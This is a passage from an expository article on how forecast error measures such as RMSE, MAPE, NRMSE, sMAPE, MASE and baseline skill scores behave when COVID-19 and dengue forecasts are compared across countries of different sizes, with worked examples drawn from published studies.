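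Their figures also need checking. The text gives an RMSE of 420 for the United States and calls it small beside daily counts of up to 48,529, but the table gives 786. The table also lists a standard deviation of the errors that is larger than the RMSE in every country, which is impossible if both columns describe the same errors, because the squared RMSE equals the variance plus the squared bias. Rounding, or dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, could explain only a tiny excess, but in 19 countries the standard deviation is between 2.5 and 3.3 times the RMSE. For the United States it is 23,792, or 30 times the RMSE. That entry is probably a misprint, since moving the decimal point one place would bring the ratio down to 3.0, but the factor of about three in the other countries remains unexplained. If the standard deviations are right, the true RMSEs are at least about three times the published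 ones in most countries.

Aung, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A novel bidirectional LSTM deep learning approach for COVID-19 forecasting*, predicted daily new cases 14 days ahead for 190 countries and territories in January 2021. Their main model's five best and five worst results came from entirely different countries depending on whether they ranked the forecasts by mean squared error or by percentage error in total cases over the period. By mean squared error, which puts countries in the same order as RMSE, the best were Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands, the Solomon Islands, Western Sahara and the MS Zaandam, a cruise ship that the case database lists alongside countries. The worst were the United States, Spain, the United Kingdom, Brazil and France. By percentage error, the best were Singapore, Montenegro, Belgium, Congo (Kinshasa) and Slovakia, and the worst were Tajikistan, the Central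 African Republic, Uganda, Cyprus and Australia. Aung and colleagues conclude that it is hard to judge how well the model works from MAE and RMSE alone.

*Forecasting COVID-19 Cases Using Alpha-Sutte Indicator* (Attanayake and Perera, 2020) avoided the problem by reporting only MAPE for its cumulative forecasts in eight countries. The MAPE was 0.11% for the United States and 0.12% for New Zealand. Because the United States had about 7 million cases and New Zealand had 1,800, these similar percentages correspond to errors of nearly 8,000 cases and about 2 cases, respectively.

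Readers can also mistake a small RMSE for a sign of good fit when the figure itself is wrong. *Using outbreak data to estimate the dynamic COVID-19 landscape in Eastern Africa* reports RMSEs between 1.67 and 9.97 for total cases in four countries and cites them as evidence that the model fits well. But it gives an MAE of 10.52 and an RMSE of 9.97 for Ethiopia, and an MAE of 2.53 and an RMSE of 1.98 for Uganda. An MAE can never exceed the RMSE of the same errors, so in each pair, either at least one figure must be wrong or the two must come from different data.

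Some papers use the name RMSE for a different measure. *Forecasting of the COVID-19 pandemic situation of Korea* uses "RMSE" specifically to compare regions with different numbers of cases. Ordinary RMSE would be a poor choice for this, but the paper's formula divides the squared errors by the squared deviations of the data from their mean, so the result is a ratio rather than a number of cases. A reader should check the formula before deciding whether a comparison between places makes sense.

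### What an average RMSE describes

There are two common ways to combine RMSEs from several countries. Suppose there are $m$ countries with equally many forecasts, and $R_c$ is the RMSE of country $c$. One can average the RMSEs, or pool all the squared errors and take the root at the end:

$$\text{mean RMSE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} R_c \qquad \text{pooled RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} R_c^2}$$

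For the LSTM in Yu and colleagues' table, the mean RMSE is about 7,400 cases and the pooled RMSE is about 13,300. If a paper reports an "overall RMSE" without a formula, readers can't tell which of the two it is. The pooled figure is never smaller than the mean, for the same reason that an RMSE is never smaller than an MAE. Pooling also gives more weight to countries with more forecasts, unless the evaluator corrects for this.

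Neither figure describes a typical country. The LSTM's RMSE was below its mean of 7,400 in ten of the 15 countries, and in Taiwan it was 3. The United States accounts for 38% of the sum of RMSEs and 66% of the pooled squared error. If the LSTM had forecast the ten countries with the smallest errors perfectly, its mean RMSE would have fallen by about 10% and its pooled RMSE by only 0.6%. Reducing the error in the United States by less than 1% would have lowered the pooled RMSE just as much.

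The choice between the two averages can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1,000 in a large country and 100 in a small one, and model B has RMSEs of 900 and 300. Model A has the lower mean RMSE (550 against 600), but model B has the lower pooled RMSE (671 against 711), because pooling gives still more weight to the large country.

An average also changes with the places it covers, even if no forecast gets better or worse. In *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting with graph-based transformer*, Ezzat, Malek and colleagues (2026) pooled the squared errors of next-day forecasts within three groups of Brazilian cities: the 40 most populous (38 of which entered the model), 1,305 with cleaner data, and the full set of more than 5,300. The pooled RMSE of one of their neural networks was 3,874 cases in the first group, 733 in the second and 499 in the third. A relative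 measure, which divides each error by the sum of the forecast and the observed count, changed much less, at 83%, 95% and 89%. Ezzat and colleagues describe the move from all cities to the cleaned group and then to the largest cities as bringing significant gains in accuracy, although the RMSE rose nearly eightfold. A change in RMSE between these groups doesn't show whether the forecasts got better or worse, because the groups differ in the sizes of their cities.

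They do recognise that cities with very high counts, such as Brasília, dominated the RMSE, and their results let us estimate by how much. The naive forecast, which they call persistence, needs no training and is therefore the same in every group. Its pooled RMSE was 5,482 in the 38 large cities and 1,035 in the cleaned set of 1,305. If the larger group includes the 38 cities and covers the same days, those cities account for about 82% of its squared error, although they are only 3% of its cities.

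A doubtful entry can dominate an average, just as a large country can. Eltoukhy and colleagues compared their network with an older method, which had an RMSE of 49,492 cases a day in Spain. That figure makes up 64% of the older method's total RMSE over 20 countries. The new network reduced mean RMSE by 95%, but the reduction in the median country was 71%.

Averages are even harder to interpret when their units are unclear. *Real-time Prediction of the Daily Incidence of COVID-19 in 215 Countries* reports a mean RMSE of 9.27 over 215 countries and territories, with a range from 1.81 to 24.40. The highest value is only about 13 times the lowest, whereas the LSTM's highest RMSE in Yu and colleagues' 15 countries is about 12,500 times its lowest. A 13-fold range is implausible for raw daily counts, so the 9.27 is probably in rescaled or transformed units rather than cases per day.

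### Letting one country choose the model

A forecaster who needs a single model for many countries might choose the one with the lowest average error. The table shows which model that would be for different averages of Yu and colleagues' results. It uses a corrected MAPE for ARIMA in Mexico, and the correction is explained below.

| Summary over the 15 countries | LSTM | MLP | ARIMA | FNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
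| Mean RMSE | 7,390 | 17,500 | 28,100 | 41,600 |
| Mean RMSE without the United States | 4,940 | 15,500 | 13,700 | 26,700 |
| Pooled RMSE | 13,300 | 32,100 | 63,900 | 86,200 |
| Median RMSE | 2,270 | 6,530 | 6,070 | 9,160 |
| Geometric mean RMSE | 1,290 | 3,650 | 3,880 | 4,680 |
| Mean MAPE | 0.49% | 2.44% | 2.54% | 2.53% |
| Mean MAPE without Thailand | 0.28% | 0.86% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| Median MAPE | 0.27% | 0.50% | 0.68% | 1.05% |

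The LSTM leads in every row, but the choice between the MLP and ARIMA depends on one country. The MLP has the lower mean RMSE, at 17,500 cases against ARIMA's 28,100, but ARIMA had the lower RMSE in ten of the 15 countries and has the lower mean when the United States is excluded. When errors are pooled, the United States accounts for 86% of ARIMA's squared error and the United Kingdom for 68% of the MLP's, so the comparison is mostly between ARIMA's forecast for the United States and the MLP's forecast for the United Kingdom. Similarly, the FNN's mean RMSE is 48% higher than ARIMA's, even though the FNN did better in eight countries.

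Using mean MAPE instead stops the United States from dominating the average, but Thailand then dominates it. Thailand reported 224 cases in November and 3,155 in December, and three of the models had a MAPE of about 24% there. Thailand accounts for 62% to 67% of the sum of MAPEs for each of those three models, and excluding it lowers their mean MAPEs from about 2.5% to around 1%. For the LSTM, Thailand accounts for 46% of the sum.

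With the figures as printed, ARIMA's mean MAPE is 2.60%, slightly worse than the FNN's 2.53%. But the printed MAPE for Mexico, 1.24%, does not fit the MAE of 4,841 cases. The other models' errors imply that Mexico's total was about 1.4 million, so the MAPE should be about 0.35%. That number appears in the neighbouring column, for mean percentage error, but its sign is opposite to that of the mean error in cases, so it may be in the wrong column. Using 0.35% lowers ARIMA's mean MAPE to 2.54%, almost the same as the FNN's, so most of the gap between the two models probably comes from a misprint.

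Taking the median RMSE limits the effect of a single extreme country, but the result still depends on scale. The four medians in the table are the errors for Canada (LSTM), Mexico (MLP), Greece (ARIMA) and Chile (FNN), so comparing them means comparing forecasts of four different epidemics. Hewamalage and colleagues also point out that a median can hide very large errors on some series, which a mean would reveal.

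In Aung and colleagues' results, the median RMSE favours ARIMA, but the mean might well favour their main neural network because of the error in a single country. Across the 190 countries, ARIMA had a median RMSE of 161 cases a day, against 209 for the network. But ARIMA's largest RMSE was 98,098, against 52,940 for the network. That difference alone raises ARIMA's mean by 238 cases a day relative to the network's, which is more than either model's median.

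The geometric mean, which multiplies the $m$ RMSEs together and takes the $m$-th root, handles scale better. If every count and forecast for one country were 1,000 times as large, every model's geometric mean would rise by the same factor, $1{,}000^{1/m}$, and the ratios between models would stay the same. By this measure, the MLP and ARIMA differ by only 6%. However, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain, a nearly perfect forecast for one series can outweigh poor forecasts for all the others. If the FNN's RMSE in Taiwan fell from 7 cases to a hundredth of a case, an improvement of no practical use, the model's geometric mean would drop from 4,680 to about 3,010 and the FNN would move from last place to second.

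*Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes an earlier case of this problem in the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. Arnold Zellner had declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield then re-examined the data and found that the RMSE ranking depended mostly on five of the series.

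Armstrong and Collopy tested how stable such rankings are. They divided 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the competition into five groups each and ranked the same methods in every group. If a measure identifies the better methods reliably, the rankings should agree. For RMSE, the average rank correlation between groups was 0.20, and for quarterly forecasts two years ahead it was −0.13. The average was 0.50 for MAPE and 0.70 for a count of how often a method beat a forecast of no change. They calculated that, for forecasts one year ahead, an evaluator would need 170 series with RMSE to get evidence as strong as that count provides with 18.

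That is nearly the number of countries in the world. The figure comes from economic and demographic data, so it does not carry over exactly to epidemics, and the simple count is stable partly because it ignores how large the errors are. RMSE rankings also become more stable with more data. With 18 annual series, the RMSE ranking had almost no correlation (0.03) with a ranking based on errors relative to a no-change forecast, but with all 90 series the correlation was 0.79. Studies of five or 15 countries are at the unreliable end of this range.

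Averaging over periods can mislead in the same way as averaging over countries. Ezzat and colleagues tested models on Spanish provinces in three successive periods, the last of which included a large wave. The GCRN neural network had RMSEs of 109, 103 and 1,423, while the persistence forecast had 132, 178 and 1,036. The network did better in two of the three periods, but its average RMSE was worse, at 545 against 449. On these results, a health service would choose the network if it wanted good forecasts between waves, but not if it was concerned mainly with the peak.

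The LSTM's lead in Yu and colleagues' study does not depend on any of these choices, since it had the lowest RMSE in 11 of the 15 countries. But the results for Thailand are a reason for caution. The other three models' forecasts there were too low on all 14 days, by about 1,500 cases on average, as expected if an outbreak began after their data ended. The LSTM's forecasts were off by only about 200. It may have received each day's actual total before predicting the next, which would be much easier than forecasting 14 days from a single date. If so, that would also partly explain its low errors in other countries.

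Even a model that really is more accurate on average may not be the best choice for a particular country. The FNN had the worst mean RMSE of the four models, but in South Korea its RMSE was 181 cases, compared with 343 for the LSTM. A South Korean health authority could compare those two figures directly because both models forecast the same totals over the same 14 days.

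## Does dividing the error by the number of cases make the comparison fair?

Dividing by the number of cases makes the comparison only partly fair. It removes most of the effect of size, but the choice of case count can reverse the ranking of countries. In Yu and colleagues' results, the LSTM's MAPE was 0.04% for Australia and 0.17% for the United States, measured against all cases since the start of the pandemic. As a share of the new cases in the 14 days of the forecast, the average error was about 5% in Australia and 1% in the United States.

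Dividing each error by that day's count, as MAPE does, also lets a forecaster improve the expected score by deliberately predicting too few cases.

### Several divisors, several answers

Normalised RMSE (NRMSE) is RMSE divided by a typical size of the data. The usual divisors are the mean of the observed values, their range (the highest minus the lowest) and their standard deviation:

$$\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\bar{y}} \qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}} \qquad \frac{\text{RMSE}}{s_y}$$

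Other relative measures start from absolute errors. Weighted MAPE (WMAPE) adds up the absolute errors and divides by the total number of cases in the period, which is the same as dividing the MAE by the mean. Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the observed count:

$$\text{WMAPE} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum |e_i|}{\sum y_i} \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{2|e_i|}{y_i + \hat{y}_i}$$

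*A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* gives sMAPE in this form, which has a maximum of 200%. The relative measure that Ezzat and colleagues used for Brazilian cities omits the factor of 2, so its maximum is 100% and every result is half as large.

The table shows these measures for the five-day example from the first section, in which reported counts rose from 100 to 500 and the last forecast was 100 too high. The right-hand column gives the results for the same forecasts treated as a running total in a country with 10,000 earlier cases.

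| Measure | New cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 45.6 cases | 45.2 cases |
| NRMSE, divided by the mean | 15.7% | 0.42% |
| NRMSE, divided by the range | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| NRMSE, divided by the standard deviation | 31.9% | 9.4% |
| WMAPE | 9.7% | 0.22% |
| MAPE | 8.3% | 0.21% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| sMAPE with the 2 | 7.9% | 0.21% |
| sMAPE without the 2 | 3.9% | 0.11% |

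So the same five forecasts of new cases have an error of 4% or 32%, depending on the formula. Readers can't interpret an NRMSE unless the paper states the divisor.

Dividing by the range or the standard deviation compares the error with how much the counts varied, not with how high they were. If a second country reported 280, 285, 290, 295 and 300 cases, with the same mean of 290 and the same forecast errors, its NRMSE would again be 15.7% with the mean as divisor, but 228% with the range and 645% with the standard deviation. These high percentages can be reasonable, because predicting 290 every day would have given an RMSE of only 7. But a country with steady counts can look far worse than one in the middle of a wave, even when both have the same RMSE and the same average count. The range has the added weakness that a single wrong entry can determine it.

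The median percentage error has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. In the example, it would still be 5% if the last forecast had been 6,000 instead of 600.

Normalising also lets a modeller combine errors measured in different units. In *Dynamic parameterization of a modified SEIRD model*, Davarci, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared their model with cumulative cases, cumulative deaths and the percentage of people with antibodies in five US states. To get a single measure of fit, they divided each RMSE by the mean of its series and took a weighted sum, giving the antibody data a lower weight because those data were less certain.

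### Past cases in the divisor

For running totals, dividing by the mean is misleading because the mean includes cases from before the forecast date, which the forecaster already knew. The next table shows the LSTM's mean absolute error in seven of the countries Yu and colleagues studied, divided by three different numbers.

| Country | MAE, cases | MAPE (share of all cases to date) | Share of 14 days' new cases | Per 100,000 people |
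|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,092 | 0.17% | 1.1% | 9.4 |
| United Kingdom | 15,561 | 0.68% | 4.0% | 22.9 |
| India | 13,038 | 0.13% | 3.6% | 0.9 |
| South Korea | 324 | 0.60% | 2.6% | 0.6 |
| Thailand | 202 | 3.44% | 14% | 0.3 |
| Australia | 12 | 0.04% | 5.1% | 0.05 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 0.38% | 5.3% | 0.01 |

Australia has the lowest MAPE of the seven, but only because it had 28,000 past cases and very few new ones. When the error is divided by new cases instead, Australia falls to fifth place and the United States moves from third to first. Yu and colleagues list cases by month, so the fourth column is calculated as if the last 14 days of December were typical of the month. The United States would still rank ahead of Australia even if all 513 of Australia's December cases had come in those 14 days, because Australia's error would be 2.3% of them, about twice the US figure.

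A tiny MAPE on a running total may mean only that the epidemic had almost stopped. In *Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases*, Ahmad, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) forecast the totals of 187 countries with four methods, one of which simply repeated the last total and so predicted no new cases. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead, this method's MAPE averaged 16.6%, but in one country it was 0.18%, lower than ARIMA's best result in any country, 0.52%.

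The same effect can make forecasts appear to improve over time. Bata, Carriveau and colleagues (2022) forecast Canada's total cases for successive two-week periods from April to July 2020 in *COVID-19 infected cases in Canada*. The MAPE of one of their models, a Gaussian process regression, fell from 6.7% in the first period to 0.6% in the last. They thought this was because the later data contained more information about the trend. But Canada's total had roughly quadrupled by then, while its new cases had dropped by about three quarters. Relative to new cases, the forecasts did not improve. Using the monthly counts in Yu and colleagues' table, the average error works out at a little over one day's new cases in April and nearly two days' in July.

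The result of dividing by new cases depends on which period they come from. The LSTM's error for Thailand was 14% of two weeks' cases at December's rate, but 194% at November's, because the outbreak began in between. When an epidemic takes off, dividing by cases from the forecast period makes the error look smaller, because the surge that the forecaster missed also increases the divisor. Using cases from before the forecast date avoids this, but they can be so few that even a small error becomes a large percentage.

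For running totals, dividing by the range is nearly the same as dividing by new cases, because the range is the number of cases added between the first and last day of the forecast. The range does not depend on how many cases the country had before then.

### Errors per 100,000 people

Dividing an error by the population and multiplying by 100,000 gives the error in cases per 100,000 people. *Analysis and Forecasting Incidence, Intensive Care Unit Admissions, and Projected Mortality* uses a similar measure, the MAE per million people, for five European countries. This measure is easy to interpret because multiplying it by the population in millions gives the error as a number of cases.

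Dividing the error by population does not, however, adjust for how intense the epidemic is. Reported cases are the product of population, infections per person and the share of infections detected, and this division removes only the effect of population. If two countries of ten million people report 50,000 and 500 cases a week, and both forecasts are 20% too high, the errors are 100 and 1 per 100,000 people.

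The United Kingdom and Thailand had nearly equal populations, so dividing by population leaves the British error 79 times as large as Thailand's (last column of the table), although Thailand's forecast was worse by both of the other relative measures. Taiwan and Australia have the smallest errors per person mainly because hardly anyone there was catching the virus. Per-person error measures how many cases the forecast missed for each resident, which can still matter when comparing the effect on health services that are about the same size per person.

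### Averaging relative errors over countries

Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, used percentage errors to compare forecasts across the world. They work at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), and its model was among those they tested. They screened 386 models and kept the seven that forecast deaths in at least five countries at least four weeks ahead and had dated, downloadable past forecasts. They measured errors in cumulative deaths after shifting each forecast to match the reported total on its release date.

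They chose percentages because epidemics differed so much in size, and medians because a few series had extremely large errors. They call the result MAPE, using the "M" for median, though most papers use it for mean. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error rose from 1.0% after one week to 26.9% after 12 weeks. At six weeks, the University of Southern California's SIKJalpha model had the lowest error, 6.9%. The error of IHME's model was 9.4%, and every model's error was below 15%.

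Errors varied more between regions. For the October forecasts, the six-week error was 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia but 11.4% in high-income countries. For the July forecasts, errors were largest in sub-Saharan Africa (24.7%) and Latin America and the Caribbean (21.6%). Friedman and colleagues explain the shift mainly by the surge in deaths that winter in the Northern Hemisphere, which many models missed. The divisor probably also played a part, because it includes past deaths. If 1,000 more people die and a forecaster predicted none of those deaths, the error is 50% in a country that had 1,000 deaths before and 10% in one that had 9,000.

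A mean of relative errors can still depend on a few countries, as it did on Thailand in Yu and colleagues' results. Wilk, Łakomiec and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of government policies on the COVID-19 pandemic unraveled by mathematical modelling*, estimated how much 13 policies reduced transmission in 42 European countries. To test their models, they forecast daily infections for December 2020 and January 2021, divided each country's RMSE by its mean daily infections in those months (NRMSE), and averaged the results. The average NRMSE was 1.68 for a model that gave each country its own basic transmission rate and 2.37 for one that used the same rate everywhere. Yet each model was best in about the same number of countries. The first had the lower average because it was behind by smaller margins in the countries where it was the less accurate of the two.

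An average NRMSE of 1.68 is also very high. If a country's daily counts have a standard deviation of half their mean, a forecast of zero infections every day has an NRMSE of only $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$. Wilk and colleagues write that, with few exceptions, these forecasts were reasonably close to the data, so a few countries with very large relative errors probably account for much of the average. The median, or a full list of errors by country, would show whether they do.

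*Integrated disease model considering mutation-induced infection waves with COVID-19 cases* (Baek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also uses MAPE to compare countries, but it measures how well a model fits past waves, not how well it forecasts new ones. Allowing for a new variant lowered the MAPE by 3.5 percentage points in one South Korean wave and by 62.7 points in one French wave. The French error must have been at least 62.7% to fall that far, so the comparison partly reflects how poor the original fit was.

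### Zeros, small counts and the direction of the error

MAPE is undefined if any day had zero reported cases, because it would require dividing by zero. Where cases average two a day, this happens on about one day in seven if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Leaving out those days biases the result, because any forecast above zero was too high on them. Very small counts cause a milder form of the problem. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a forecast of three deaths when one occurred, a 200% error that matters little to planners.

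*Forecasting the spread of COVID-19 based on policy, vaccination, and Omicron data* rejects MAPE for this reason and MAE because it depends on scale. It compares countries by WMAPE instead, which can be calculated for any country with at least one case in the whole period. Days with tiny counts no longer dominate, but within each country, the days with the most cases again tend to have the most influence.

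Ezzat and colleagues chose sMAPE because case counts often fall to low levels at the end of a wave. sMAPE avoids division by zero unless the count and the forecast are both zero, but on a day with no reported cases it takes its maximum value, 100% on their scale, whether the forecast was one case or 10,000. Their lowest sMAPE was 25% for Spain's provinces and 83% for Brazil's largest cities. An error of 83% corresponds to a forecast 11 times too high or 11 times too low. Days with no reported cases may explain part of the Brazilian figure.

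Another option is to cap the error. *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic* (Darabi, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) compared features of simulated and real waves, such as total cases and speed of growth. It used the simulated value itself as the error when the true value was zero, and limited every error to 100%. The cap prevents extreme results, but a scenario with twice the true number of cases then gets the same score as one with ten times the true number.

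Percentage errors can also be much larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong pointed out that a forecast of zero is never more than 100% wrong, but the percentage error of a forecast that is too high has no limit. If 100 people fall ill, a forecast of 10 has an error of 90% and a forecast of 1,000 has an error of 900%, although both are wrong by a factor of ten. When countries are compared, a model that misses a wave in one of them therefore gets an error of at most 100% there, while a model that predicts a wave that never comes can get an error of thousands of percent. Some of the models that Friedman and colleagues tested made the second mistake earlier in 2020, drastically overestimating deaths in many Asian and African countries.

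When the true number of cases is 100, forecasts of 10 and 1,000 both have an sMAPE of 164%, because both are wrong by a factor of ten. But a forecast of 50 has an error of 67% and a forecast of 150 only 40%, although both miss by 50 cases. Tabataba and colleagues therefore regard sMAPE as significantly biased towards large forecasts.

### The best forecast depends on the measure

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) derives the forecast that gets the best expected score under each measure. As the first section showed, this is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. For absolute percentage error, it is the median of a distorted distribution whose density is proportional to $f(y)/y$, where $f(y)$ is the probability density of the outcome $y$. Dividing by $y$ gives small outcomes more weight, so this median is lower than the ordinary one.

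Suppose next week's count has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed), with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ for its natural logarithm. Multiplying a lognormal density by $y^{\beta}$ gives another lognormal density, with a median $e^{\beta\sigma^2}$ times the old one. For MAPE, $\beta = -1$, so the best forecast is the new median, $1{,}000 \times e^{-0.25} = 779$. The table adds two less common measures that Gneiting also covers.

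| Measure | Best forecast | Formula | Chance that the true count is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 1,284 | $1{,}000\,e^{\sigma^2}$ | 31% |
| RMSE | 1,133 | $1{,}000\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ | 40% |
| MAE | 1,000 | $1{,}000$ | 50% |
| MAPE | 779 | $1{,}000\,e^{-\sigma^2}$ | 69% |
| Squared percentage error | 687 | $1{,}000\,e^{-1.5\sigma^2}$ | 77% |

A forecaster who gives the mean, 1,133, can expect a MAPE of 50%. Giving 779 instead lowers it to 38%, even though the forecaster knows nothing more about the epidemic and the forecast will be too low more than two-thirds of the time. The incentive to underestimate grows with uncertainty. The best forecast for MAPE is 961 if $\sigma$ is 0.2, but 368 if $\sigma$ is 1. A forecaster who wants a low MAPE therefore does best to underestimate most where the epidemic is least predictable and at the longest horizons, which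 is where health services most need warning of a possible surge.

Gneiting gives an extreme example from a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile financial asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always predicted the correct mean. Another, the "pessimist", always predicted 0.05, far below the average. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist's percentage error was about 18 times smaller. The pessimist also had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median was less than half the mean. Values close to zero were so common that the forecast that minimized percentage error was barely above zero.

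Influenza forecasters nevertheless commonly use MAPE. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), which discusses Gneiting's results in the context of epidemic forecasting, calls the quantity that MAPE targets "rather exotic".

Dividing all of a country's errors by one fixed number does not cause this distortion. The best forecast for NRMSE is still the mean, 1,133, and the best forecast for WMAPE is still the median, 1,000. When the divisor is calculated from the forecast period itself, this is approximately true if the period is long enough that no single count changes the divisor much.

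Gneiting advises telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a measure that suits it. Anyone comparing published forecasts can apply the same rule by checking which quantity the modellers reported. If they reported medians, WMAPE is a better choice than NRMSE or MAPE, which would both penalise forecasters for giving the median. If one country's modellers published means and another's published medians, part of any difference in relative error comes from that choice, whatever the divisor.

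## What does comparison with a simple baseline forecast add?

Comparison with a baseline forecast shows whether a model did better than a simple rule, such as repeating the last value. Dividing the model's error by the baseline's error on the same targets cancels the units, so the ratio can be compared between countries of any size. The ratio also partly adjusts for difficulty, because a sudden surge or erratic reporting usually increases both errors.

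*EpiGIS pro* (2026), which describes a disease surveillance platform, gives such figures for influenza in four countries. The model is a version of Prophet, and the baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the figure from the same time a year earlier. These are the results four weeks ahead:

| Country | RMSE of Prophet | RMSE of the baseline | Ratio | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
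| United States | 1,344.1 | 1,891.7 | 0.71 | +0.29 |
| Australia | 147.2 | 113.5 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| Japan | 50.2 | 31.2 | 1.61 | −0.61 |
| Germany | 22.1 | 8.8 | 2.51 | −1.51 |

Prophet's RMSE was 61 times as large in the United States as in Germany, but the United States was the only country where it beat the baseline. Ranking the four countries by the ratio of Prophet's RMSE to the baseline's gives the exact reverse of their ranking by RMSE alone.

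The ratio measures improvement over the baseline, which is different from accuracy. Prophet's RMSE in Germany rose from 22.1 at four weeks to 38.7 at 12 weeks, but its skill score improved from −1.51 to −0.15 because the baseline's RMSE rose faster, from 8.8 to 33.6. Papers should therefore give both errors as well as their ratio.

### Relative error and the skill score

For a model A and a baseline B that forecast the same targets, the two usual measures are

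$$\text{relative MAE} = \frac{\text{MAE}_A}{\text{MAE}_B} \qquad \text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{error}_A}{\text{error}_B}.$$

Like MAPE, neither measure depends on scale. A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. The score can be calculated from MAE, RMSE or another error measure, but the choice affects the result. Weather forecasters have long used mean squared error, which would raise the American skill score in the table from 0.29 to 0.50 for the same forecasts.

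Reich, Lessler and colleagues (2016), in *Case Study in Evaluating Time Series Prediction Models*, recommend relative MAE partly because it is easy to explain. A value of 0.8 means that the model's forecasts were on average 20% closer to the truth than the baseline's. They also advise averaging the errors before dividing, because dividing each error by the baseline's error on the same day gives an enormous result whenever the baseline is almost exactly right. When both errors are normally distributed around zero, these daily ratios follow a Cauchy distribution, whose extremes are so frequent that it has no finite variance.

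### Dengue forecasts in two Thai provinces

Reich and colleagues applied relative MAE to dengue haemorrhagic fever in Bangkok, which reported 185,927 cases between 1968 and 2010, and Chiang Mai, which reported 35,938. Their Poisson regression model predicted the number of cases in each two-week period from the season and from recent changes in the provinces with the most closely correlated case counts. They left out each year from 2000 to 2009 in turn, fitted the model to the other years and forecast the missing year up to 13 periods (six months) ahead. They therefore fitted the model partly to data from later years, which a real forecaster would not have had.

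The first baseline repeated the last value. The final column below multiplies its MAE by the relative MAE.

| Province and horizon | MAE of the last value | Relative MAE of the model | MAE of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok, two weeks | 42.9 | 0.99 | 42 |
| Chiang Mai, two weeks | 7.8 | 0.97 | 8 |
| Bangkok, six months | 169.5 | 0.76 | 129 |
| Chiang Mai, six months | 44.2 | 0.49 | 22 |

Two weeks ahead, the model's error was more than five times as large in Bangkok as in Chiang Mai, but in both provinces the model was almost no better than a baseline that repeats the last value. Six months ahead, the model looks much better than the baseline, especially in Chiang Mai, where its error was half as large.

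The six-month results look less impressive against two other baselines, the median of all past periods and the median for the time of year. In Bangkok, the overall median was more accurate than the model from the sixth period onwards. In Chiang Mai, where dengue is more seasonal, the seasonal median was more accurate than the model from the fourth period onwards. Neither baseline was stronger in both provinces, as the seasonal median's error was 51% larger than the overall median's in Bangkok but 24% smaller in Chiang Mai.

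### Scaling by past errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) takes its divisor from the training data, the past values used to fit the model. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* as a standard measure for comparing series. If the training data are $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and $d_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ is the change from one value to the next, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{mean of } |d_t|} \qquad \text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{\text{mean of } d_t^2}},$$

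where the MAE and RMSE are those of the forecasts, and the means cover all $T-1$ changes in the training data.

MASE divides the forecasts' average error by the average error of a naive forecast that always repeats the previous value. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the equivalent for squared errors. A MASE of 2 means the forecasts missed by twice as much, on average, as the naive forecast did one step ahead in the training data.

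Unlike relative MAE, MASE can be used to judge a single forecast, because its divisor comes from many past values. It is undefined only if all the training values are equal. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, also supports MASE because it fits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while several other measures do not.

MASE is hard to interpret at long horizons because it compares a forecast for months ahead with a naive forecast for the next period. If the naive errors in the Thai training data were similar to those in the test years, then at six months, repeating the last value would have a MASE of about 4 in Bangkok and 5.7 in Chiang Mai. The Poisson model would score about 3 in both, which looks poor even though the model easily beat that baseline.

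A quiet training period can also inflate MASE. Suppose a country had so few cases in training that its daily count changed by an average of one case a day, and an outbreak then brought 500 cases a day. A forecast that misses by 10%, or 50 cases, has a MASE of 50. In a country whose daily count changed by an average of 400 in training and then averaged 4,000, the same 10% miss has a MASE of 1. Relative MAE avoids this problem because it divides by the baseline's error during the forecast period, when the outbreak increases that error too.

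Reporting habits also affect the divisor. A country that reports few cases at weekends has large day-to-day changes, which lower its MASE without making its forecasts better. Using weekly counts removes most of this effect.

### A fair baseline for running totals

Repeating the last total, which amounts to predicting no new cases, is a weak baseline. If $N$ people fall ill by the end of the forecast period and the model predicts $\hat{N}$, the relative error of the final total is

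$$\frac{|\hat{N} - N|}{N},$$

which is just the percentage error in new cases. The model beats this baseline with any forecast above zero and below twice the true number.

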